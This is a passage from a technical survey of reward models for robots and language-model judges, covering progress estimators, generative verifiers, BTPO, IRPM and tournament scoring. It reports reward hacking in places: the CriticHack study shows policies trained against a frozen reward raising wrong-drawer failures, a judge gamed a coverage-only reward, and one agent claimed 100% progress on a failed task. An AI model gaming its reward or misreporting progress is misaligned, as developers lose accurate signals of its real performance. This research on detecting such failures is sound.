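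Extra cameras help if the model can combine their views. GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared three views at once. This was also better than taking a majority vote over its separate judgements of each view. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one image, did not improve.

### CriticHack: training against a frozen reward

These tests measure a reward model's errors on existing attempts, but training can make the attempts that trigger those errors more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CriticHack* with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer. They trained a policy to maximise Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, while keeping Robometer itself fixed. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot actually opened.

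| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A developer who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training against Robometer was working. The rate of wrong-drawer failures differed by 9.2 points between Robometer and the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. In 120 real-robot trials per condition, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward.

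Checking Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure was high because more than three-quarters of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise.

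Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Let $p_\beta(c)$ be the resulting frequency of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy has moved only a little,

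$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

where both averages are over the initial policy's attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes grew at the expense of low-scoring failures. This happens even though Robometer ranks successes slightly higher.

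Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most. In one restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steered its movements. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate in both GRPO runs, and success fell.

The formula uses only attempts from before training, so developers can apply it in advance. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while another cube stood nearby. The robot mainly chose between the two cubes, so the relevant comparison was with the average score of correct stacks. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training against Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two, wrong-cube stacks disappeared. The formula was right in all nine studies, seven of which were predicted before training. Applying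 it takes 120–512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040.

They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and Robometer scores the altered images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The experiments cover just two simulated tasks, so it remains uncertain how often ordinary training produces this problem.

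### Selecting attempts and shaping behaviour

To select among finished attempts, a developer only needs the model to rank them correctly. Scoring errors midway through an attempt don't matter, but the model must still rank attempts with plausible mistakes below successful ones. A filter that used Robometer's scores on the drawer task would keep many wrong-drawer attempts, and training on the selected attempts would teach the policy to repeat the mistake.

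Shaping is more demanding because every change in the score becomes feedback. With the median specialised model from RRM-Bench-1K, the robot would receive a penalty in about a quarter of the seconds when it was making progress. With potential-based shaping and a reward for true success, such errors can slow learning but don't change the best policy. In the drawer experiment, the learned score was the whole reward, so nothing corrected its mistakes. In training, it is therefore safest to use current progress models as a shaping potential alongside a reliable success signal, and to measure separately the failures that look most like success.

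### Progress in text agents

A benchmark like RRM-Bench-1K is harder to build for agents that work through text, such as those that shop online or answer customers. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state that progress in tasks with only a final reward has no objective ground truth, so they can't measure the accuracy of progress estimates directly. Restoring a state and continuing from it repeatedly doesn't provide a ground truth, because it measures one policy's chance of success.

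In one paper's method, an agent estimates its progress while it acts, then reviews the finished attempt and estimates its progress again for each step. Changes in the second set of estimates become part of the reward. The paper evaluates the estimates using several substitutes for accuracy, mainly the average gap between the estimates for successful and failed attempts at the same step. On WebShop, the gap for a 7-billion-parameter model was about zero when it estimated progress during the task, and 19.3 percentage points when it did so afterwards with the new training.

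This comparison favours the later estimates, because the model already has the outcome of the attempt. The model is also prompted to start near 0, end near 100 after a success, and generally not let the values fall. A large gap isn't necessarily correct either, because an agent that chooses the right shirt and then buys the wrong size may have made just as much progress as a successful agent until the last few steps.

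Another substitute measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line over time, but it has the same flaw as the frame-order test. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent without the new training had an $R^2$ of 0.97 (1 is a perfect line) in both successful and failed attempts, so its estimates tracked elapsed time almost exactly.

The new training raised agents' average success on WebShop by 5.8 to 11.6 percentage points compared with training with progress prompts alone. As with robots, this doesn't establish that the agents' progress estimates were accurate. In one failed attempt, the agent mistook a casual T-shirt for a dress shirt and reported 100% progress.

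*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives each task a written list of subgoals and uses a language model to judge which of them the agent has met. This ties progress to the task instead of to time or the final outcome, but the result depends on the list and on the judge. An agent that finds a valid route the list doesn't include may get too little credit. The paper's summary measure also takes the best final result from several attempts, so it doesn't test whether the score would fall when an agent undid its own work. A direct test would only need to check the direction of the change. For example, the progress score should go down if a shopping agent removes the correct item from its basket.

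## What changes when the reward model reasons before it judges?

A scalar reward model has to score a response in one pass, however much work it would take to check. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text or as token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word), and it can write out its reasoning first. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows how this helps with a school maths problem. Two streaming services normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both, and a wrong solution puts the price of the pair at 8 dollars. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. A generative model wrote out the calculation, arrived at 16 dollars, and scored the solution 0.0015.

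Reasoning also makes the reward model harder to train. Preference data record which response an annotator preferred but not why, so they don't show what the model should write before its verdict.

### From written reasoning to a reward

Developers get a reward out of the generated text in three main ways:

| Output after the reasoning | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, "A" or "B" | Both responses | The verdict can change when the responses swap places |
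| A written score, such as 7 out of 10 | One response, or both | Two responses often get the same score |
| The probability of the word "Yes" in reply to a question such as "Is this response good?" | One response | The probability varies with the reasoning that came before it |

In the last design, developers read the probability of "Yes" directly from the network's output, so they get a continuous score without the model having to write the word. A verdict doesn't give either response a score, so developers have to convert it before using it in training.

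Zhang and colleagues introduced the "Yes" probability for checking maths solutions. They trained on solutions marked right or wrong, rather than on preferences. For each solution they sampled 32 pieces of reasoning and averaged the probabilities, which reduces the effect of an error in any one piece. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, choosing among candidate solutions this way raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

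In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained verdict models on 61,000 preference pairs. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with held-out preferences 52% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. After training, the best verdict model with reasoning scored about the same as a verdict model without reasoning and a Bradley-Terry model, all at 73–74%. The verdict models clearly outperformed the Bradley-Terry model on kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

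The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it learned to reason. When it learned to imitate its own arguments that had reached a correct verdict, accuracy stayed at 67%. When it also learned to avoid arguments that had reached a wrong one, accuracy rose to 74%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that imitation also did little for a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing, raising its accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

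### Rewarding correct verdicts

In 2025, several groups switched from imitation to reinforcement learning to train the judge. The judge is the policy, so it writes reasoning and a verdict, and is rewarded if the verdict matches the recorded preference.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to first sort the prompt into one of two types. For a maths, coding or knowledge-heavy prompt, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its own solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected a long list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred that list because it was comprehensive and well organised.

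The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 explanations by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to the correct verdict. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. With a 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding the rubrics and the sorting step raised it to 90.8%, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, skipping imitation also made training unstable, and the reward dropped sharply near the end.

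RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. But the better of its two 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 73.9%, lower than the 77.5% for a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges without human labels. For each of 17,000 user prompts, a language model produced a good response by answering the prompt and a bad one by answering a distorted version of it. Another 5,000 pairs set a correct maths solution against an incorrect one. The judges started from ordinary Llama models, with no imitation stage. On a large benchmark called PPE, the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge scored 69.6% overall, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored 67.5%. J1's lead came from telling correct answers from incorrect ones (72.9%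 against 66.7%), while the Bradley-Terry model was better at predicting human users' votes (68.3% against 66.3%). The two models differ in size and training data, so these results only hint at where reasoning helps.

J1 also reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in 36.8% of PPE's correctness pairs when the responses swapped places. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each response alone from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the preferred response gets the higher score. This version can't have an order bias, but it gave tied scores to 9.4% of pairs. It scored the right response higher in 53.8% of pairs, while the best two-response version was right in both orders in 43.9%.

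*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) provides the cleanest test of the reasoning itself. It trained two kinds of judge from the same starting models on the same data of about 420,000 pairs, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that answered at once. At 32 billion parameters, the two were nearly level on RewardBench overall, with 91.2% for the reasoning judge and 90.4% for the other. The reasoning judge did better on the benchmark's reasoning questions (98.3% to 90.9%) but worse on its difficult chat questions (81.1% to 85.1%). Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly on questions whose answers have to be worked out.

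### The reasoning as a hidden variable

Many different arguments could lead to the same recorded preference. In statistical terms, the reasoning is a latent variable, meaning that it isn't in the data and a model has to average over the possible arguments to predict the preference.

One response to this problem is to supply the missing reasoning. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to write a justification for the known verdict on a pair of responses. From several candidates, they keep one that is likely for that pair but unlikely in general, which filters out boilerplate. The judge then learns to produce the justification and the verdict. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for a generative model without reasoning. The judge also trained on 1.5 million extra pairs without human labels,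 so not all of the gain comes from the justifications. The weakness of this approach is that an argument written to defend a known verdict may not help a judge reach it.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, a paper first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, average over the judge's own reasoning instead. Their judge reads one response $y$, samples a piece of reasoning $o$, which I will call a thought, and gives a probability of "Yes" that depends on both. The response's overall score is the average of that probability over all the thoughts the judge might have:

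$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the judge, and the prompt is left out to keep the notation short. Writing $p^+$ for the preferred response's score and $p^-$ for the other's, the chance of the recorded preference is

$$P(y^+\succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p$ as the score, because $\sigma(\log p^+ - \log p^-)$ gives the same fraction. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, just as only the difference between scores matters in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, where the zero point is arbitrary. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same prediction as 0.02 and 0.01, so a "Yes" probability trained this way is not the chance that a response is good.

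Suppose the judge has two equally likely thoughts about each response. For the preferred response they lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and for the other response to 0.4 and 0.2. There are at least three ways to turn these four numbers into a chance of the recorded preference:

- *Average first, then divide.* The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 0.6/0.9 = 0.67.
- *Divide first, then average.* The four possible pairings of thoughts give 0.69, 0.82, 0.43 and 0.60, with an average of 0.63.
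- *Count wins.* The preferred response has the higher number in three of the four pairings, which gives 0.75.

Feng and colleagues use 0.67, which is a modelling choice as well as a statistical one. An annotator who forms one impression of each response before choosing might be closer to 0.63. Averaging first gives each response a single score, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

Rewarding correct verdicts optimises the win count. For J1's version that scores responses separately, the expected reward is exactly the win count. For a judge that reads both responses, the expected reward is the probability that its verdict is right, which also does not depend on margins. If training raised the 0.3 in the example to 0.39, the win count would not change. If training raised it to 0.41, the preferred response would win every pairing and the reward could not increase further, although the averaged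 probability would still be only 0.69.

### The gradient of Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

A standard way to train a model with a latent variable is to maximise a lower bound that is easier to calculate. It relies on the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This doesn't work here because the denominator $p^+ + p^-$ also contains averages, and there the same inequality points in the wrong direction. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient directly. The loss is $-\log P(y^+\succ y^-)$, and differentiating it gives

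$$\nabla \ell = -\,\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\,\big(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong choice. This misjudgement weight is close to 1 for a pair that the judge gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it has already learned. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has the same weight. (One equation in the paper prints $p^+$ in the numerator, which contradicts the derivation and is presumably a typo.)

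The remaining terms are gradients of the logarithm of an average. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can estimate the top and the bottom from the same $n$ sampled thoughts:

$$\nabla\log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\omega_i\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i) + \nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid y)\big], \qquad \tilde\omega_i = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i)}{\sum_j \pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_j)}$$

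The first term in the brackets changes the probability of "Yes" after a given thought, and the second changes how likely the judge is to have that thought. Each thought's weight $\tilde\omega_i$ is its share of the total "Yes" probability for that response, so the weights add up to 1. In the example, the misjudgement weight is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33:

| Response | "Yes" probability | Share within the response | Share × 0.33, with sign |
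|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Preferred | 0.3 | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| Other | 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.11 |

Training most strongly reinforces the reasoning that led the model to identify the better response, and most strongly discourages the reasoning that led it to rate the worse response too highly.

The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of thoughts grows, but it is biased when there are few. With one thought per response, that thought's share would always be 1. The misjudgement weight would then be larger after a poor thought about the preferred response than after a good one, so training would reinforce the poor thought more. Feng and colleagues sample four thoughts per response. They also depart from the formula by updating the thoughts with GRPO. In the example, this would make the preferred response's weaker thought less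 likely instead of slightly more likely, because its share is below average.

### How the two approaches compared

Feng and colleagues tested their method, BTPO, on three kinds of preference: helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and maths. Each had 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs and about 800 to 1,000 test pairs. They trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without an imitation stage. These are the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model:

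| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| Verdict on two responses, no reasoning | 68.7% | 50.2% | 81.0% |
| Reward for a correct verdict, two responses | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Reward for correctly ordered scores | 59.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| BTPO | 70.4% | 60.1% | 87.6% |

BTPO scored highest for every base model on every dataset. Its lead over the best alternative was typically about 2 percentage points and was largest in maths, at 3 to 9 points. Elsewhere the paper reports 61.4% and 85.4% for the same model on instruction following and maths. This may be a copying error, since two of the smaller models have the same figures. If 85.4% is correct, however, the lead over Bradley-Terry in maths would be within the noise of an 841-pair test.

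The failure of the verdict rewards is more striking than BTPO's lead, because a judge that has just trained on 16,000 maths pairs ought to do better than 54%. Formatting explains part of the failure. Feng and colleagues raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%, and they say such scores typically came from answers in the wrong format. On instruction following and maths, half of the 16 results for the two verdict-reward methods are exactly 50.0%. These judges may have failed to produce a usable verdict, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how well they reason.

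To check this, the researchers tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had already learned its format by imitation. It scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%, and further training on their data barely changed these scores. That is better evidence against the verdict reward. But their prompt for judges that read two responses leaves out the instructions to write a rubric or solve the problem first. If they also used that prompt for RM-R1, it would have put the model at a disadvantage.

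In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the misjudgement weight from BTPO lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 81.6% to 62.1% in maths, and from 61.4% to 58.5% on instruction following. All three results were below those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This makes sense because the objective without the weight is $\log p^+ - \log p^-$, which has no upper limit. The judge can always increase it by pushing $p^-$ closer to zero on a pair it already gets right.

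The ablation doesn't establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the missing weight was the problem with earlier methods. They describe those methods as treating every pair alike, but GRPO provides no training signal when rewards are equal, so the earlier methods already stop training on pairs that the judge always gets right. They also learn nothing from pairs that the judge always gets wrong, whereas BTPO gives such pairs nearly their full weight.

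Another comparison suggests that thoughts are useful only if the model generating them has been trained to do so. Giving a Bradley-Terry model thoughts from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model changed its accuracy by less than 1 point on each dataset.

### Why the verdict reward worked elsewhere

RM-R1, J1 and the judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* all performed well when trained with a reward for correct verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, training with this reward raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised the score only to 64.7%. Several differences could explain why Feng and colleagues found the opposite.

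The starting model can affect whether training a reasoning judge succeeds. *Reward Reasoning Model* began with models that had already learned to reason at length, and RM-R1 used an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tried to train a generative judge by reinforcement learning from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model and failed, then succeeded with a 49-billion-parameter model that reasons before it responds. However, J1 improved on ordinary starting models, so starting with a model that already reasons is not strictly necessary.

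J1's data may have made up for this. One response in each pair is worse by construction, so the labels contain few of the near-ties and disagreements found in human preferences. The labels in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* came from another judge model, which is presumably more consistent than a group of people. A reward of 1 or 0 is much less noisy with both sets of labels than on the helpfulness data, where even the best method agreed with the annotators only 72% of the time.

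Model size and computation matter too. Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1 gained more from training at larger sizes, and that its accuracy rose as they increased the token limit from 512 to 8,192. Feng and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 tokens in training and used one thought per response in testing. They also tested each judge on the kind of data it had trained on. Mahan and colleagues had already found that reasoning gave no advantage over a Bradley-Terry model in that setting.

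BTPO is therefore the better-supported choice for a small judge that starts from an ordinary model and learns from human preferences. Its advantage may shrink for a large model that already reasons well, and Feng and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters.

### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

A judge that guesses between two possible verdicts is right half the time. Suppose a judge understands 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. A reward for correct verdicts reinforces the reasoning behind those guesses as strongly as sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2024, when they found that explanations selected for their correct verdicts were often poor. They improved the explanations by giving a correct solution to the model that wrote them.

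*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often judges choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. It used preference data in which annotators had explained their choices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether a judge's main criticisms matched the annotators'. Among correct verdicts, the share with flawed criticism was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct, but the human preferred it because the other contained historical errors. On maths problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the paper found almost no correct answers with invalid reasoning.

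These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The test counts a criticism as flawed if it differs from the annotator's, but there can be more than one good reason to prefer a response. The researchers validated the method on only 49 examples, where it agreed with their own labels 92% of the time.

To fix this, they also reward the criticism. A wrong verdict scores 0, a correct verdict scores 1, and a correct verdict whose main points match the human explanation gets a bonus. They measure the match with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra points. Rewarding only the share of human points that the judge covers led to reward hacking, as one would expect when extra criticisms carry no penalty. The bonus applies only to correct verdicts because giving it to wrong ones made training stall.

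Few datasets include human explanations, so Wang and colleagues train a second reward model on the examples that have them and use it to predict the bonus for the rest. They keep updating this model as the judge changes, since its accuracy otherwise declines during training. Giving the bonus only where explanations exist worked worse than not using it at all.

With the same data and settings, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, which is not the average of the seven scores it reports.) The improvement was small but appeared on all seven. The criticisms also became more specific. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus, and "incorrect" and "unusable" appeared more often, while "comprehensive" and "clear" appeared less often.

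BTPO doesn't solve this problem, because it weights a thought by the probability of "Yes" that follows it, regardless of the thought's content. In one of the paper's examples, which compares two answers to a request for a cappuccino recipe, the preferred answer refers to a picture that it never provides. The trained judge counted this in the answer's favour, as a helpful visual reference.

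## How can a generative judge score a single response or a single step?

Preference data consist of pairs, and many generative judges only pick the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for each response. Group-relative training, for example, relies on a group's average score, which can't be computed directly from pairwise verdicts. The simplest way to turn verdicts into scores is to compare every response with every other and count each one's wins. A group of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 8 responses need 28 judgements and 100 need 4,950.

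The verdicts may also be inconsistent. As J1 showed, a judge's verdict can change when the two responses swap places. Judging every pair in both orders exposes this but doubles the number of judgments. Like human preferences, verdicts can form cycles. In a cycle of three, each response wins once, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of judgements by pairing each response with one randomly chosen opponent. The judge compares each pair in both orders. A response that wins both times earns a positive reward and its opponent a negative one. If the verdicts conflict, the method treats the pair as a tie and drops both responses from training, so a prompt whose pairs all tie provides no training signal. This takes only one judgement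 per response, but the rewards depend on the random pairing. If the best of four responses is paired with the second best, the second best gets a negative reward while the third best gets a positive one for beating the worst.

### Learning to rate one response from pairs

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs but can score a single response. *IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) trains a generative judge to do the same. The judge reads one response, writes a critique and then gives a score. For each pair in the preference data, it scores each response four times. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the other response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the other response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average.

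Suppose the preferred response gets 8, 7, 8 and 5, an average of 7, and the other gets 6, 4, 5 and 7, an average of 5.5. The preferred response's 5 gets a reward of −1 because it is below 5.5, and the other response's 7 gets −1 because it is not below 7. The remaining six ratings get +1. GRPO then compares the four ratings within each response, so for the preferred response, training discourages the critique that led to the 5 and reinforces the three that led to higher scores. This requires no reference critique or correct score. If annotators marked the preferred response as "much better", a rating has to exceed the other response's average by an extra point.

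A more direct use of the Bradley-Terry model failed. Song and colleagues tried rewarding each rating $s$ of the preferred response with the average of $\sigma(s-s')$ over the other response's ratings $s'$. This reward keeps rising with the gap, so a 10 earns more than a 9 even when either would clearly rank the preferred response higher. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, which should weaken the incentive, but GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which restores it. The scores drifted to the extremes and training collapsed. With the ±1 reward, all four ratings earn the same once they are on the right side of the average, and the updates stop.

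Song and colleagues compared three kinds of judge with the same 32-billion-parameter starting model and the same 21,000 preference pairs. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Generative, reads two responses | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM, reads one response | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

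Judges that read both responses did better on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content, but IRPM was about as accurate overall. Its main weakness is ties, with both responses getting the same score in 8.2% of pairs across the benchmarks. Averaging two ratings per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one rating to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Eight ratings take eight times as much compute as one, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of responses instead of its square.

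In one training run with groups of eight responses, a pairwise judge compared each response with four others, which took 32 judgements per prompt, while IRPM took 8. Training IRPM took 22 hours longer than training a pairwise judge, but using it to train a policy saved 61 hours.

Writing critiques before scoring also improves accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version that did so averaged 74.0% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 71.6% for one that gave only scores. When GPT-5 guessed the scores from the critiques alone, its guesses correlated at 0.89 with the model's scores. This suggests that the critiques match the scores, though both could still be wrong.

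### PaTaRM

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same comparison. Its judge first learns by imitating single-response examples built from preference pairs. It then rates each response against a rubric that combines fixed criteria for the type of task with criteria generated for each prompt. The judge receives a reward of 1.2 if its rating is on the right side of the other response's average rating, meaning above it for the preferred response and below it for the rejected one. The reward rises to 1.4 if the margin is more than two points.

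When Jian and colleagues replaced these two rewards with a flat 1.3, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They attribute this to the judge getting the full reward even for a tiny margin. But IRPM also uses a flat reward, and it trained successfully even without the extra point for strong preferences, losing only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. So a flat reward can't fully explain the collapse.

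Whether PaTaRM outperforms a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data depends on the benchmark. At 14 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on RewardBench (89.9% against 87.2%), but PaTaRM scored much higher on RM-Bench (80.3% against 70.9%). Bradley-Terry training slightly lowered the starting model's RM-Bench score, which had been 73.2%. Mixing fixed and generated criteria in the rubric accounts for little of PaTaRM's performance. In an ablation, the mixed rubric scored 81.4%, generated criteria alone 81.2%, and fixed criteria alone 80.4%.

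Jian and colleagues also report that PaTaRM partly recovers when they flip half of the preference labels at random. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which response is better, so the recovery must come from what the judge had already learned.

Both methods compare ratings only within a prompt, so they leave the same arbitrary offset between prompts as Bradley-Terry training, and a 7 from either judge may not mean the same thing on two different prompts. The wording of the rating scale may keep these offsets small, but a developer who keeps every response that scores above 7 could still end up with too many responses on topics the judge rates generously.

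### A distribution over grades

Sampling several ratings is a slow way to find out how a judge's scores vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a language model to give a probability to every grade on a fixed scale. Developers read these probabilities directly from the model's output, with no written reasoning. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the grades of two responses, the predicted chance that the first wins is

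$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_k P(s_1=k)\,P(s_2<k)$$

Suppose there are three grades. The preferred response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for grades 1, 2 and 3, and the other has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The preferred response wins with probability $0.3\times0.3 + 0.6\times0.8 = 0.57$, ties with probability 0.30 and loses with probability 0.13. Training maximises the probability of a win, so it penalises ties as well as losses.

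The Bradley-Terry model is the special case of the continuous version in which each response's quality is a fixed number plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every response. The difference between two such noise terms has the logistic distribution that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Preference pairs alone don't give the grades a fixed meaning. In the example, a preferred response with grade $k$ beats the rejected one with probability $P(s_2<k)$, which is 0, 0.3 and 0.8 for the three grades. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards the top grade and rejected ones towards the bottom, even if both are mediocre. To counter this, the researchers label some of the data "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to keep each response's probability within the matching part of the scale. Within that part, training still moves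 the preferred response up and the rejected one down.

These labels barely changed how well the model ranked responses. For the 32-billion-parameter version, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 68.5% to 68.9%. The labels are more useful for setting a threshold below which a response is unacceptable.

The paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty and a two-peaked one as a sign of disagreement among annotators. The distributions can represent both, but pairwise choices constrain only the probability that one response beats the other, and many different pairs of distributions give a probability of 0.57.

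### Tournaments

Song and colleagues describe two ways to make fewer comparisons while keeping a two-response judge. A knockout tournament among $n$ responses needs roughly $n\log n$ comparisons, and comparing every response with a single reference response needs about $n$. They add that the loss of accuracy from using a single reference has not been measured.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Swiss-style tournament, as in chess, where nobody is eliminated and each round pairs competitors with similar records. A group of $n$ attempts, for $n$ of five or more, plays at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2$ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight attempts therefore need at most 5 rounds of 4 comparisons, or 20 instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The saving grows with group size, and by the same formula 100 attempts would need at most 9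 rounds of 50, or 450 comparisons instead of 4,950.

Wu and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt instead of counting wins, which would be unfair because the attempts face different opponents. The judge marks each preference as slight, clear or strong, and stronger preferences count for more in the fit. A penalty on large scores keeps an undefeated attempt's score finite.

They apply this to software agents' failed attempts at a task, including groups in which every attempt failed and ordinary group-relative training would provide no learning signal. The judge picks the failed attempt that made more useful progress, for example by searching the right part of the code or making a plausible edit. The fitted scores become bonuses between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed attempt always scores below a successful one, which receives 1.

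The judge is the policy itself, given a reference solution that the policy doesn't see while working. On SWE-bench Verified, this method raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 32.1% to 34.7% and a 32-billion-parameter agent's from 34.4% to 35.5%. In a shorter run, the full method reached 33.2%, compared with 30.9% for random bonuses of the same size and 31.0% for no bonus. The judge's ranking therefore seems to contain information about progress, though the gains are small and the judge had considerable help from the reference solution.

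### Judging a step of a mathematics solution

The tournament judge still evaluates only finished attempts. To score an unfinished solution, a judge has to evaluate whether the latest step helped before the outcome is available.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual steps in mathematical solutions. Its judge reads the problem and the steps so far, analyses the latest step in words, and writes a short Python program to check it. After running the program and reading the result, the judge answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the step's score.

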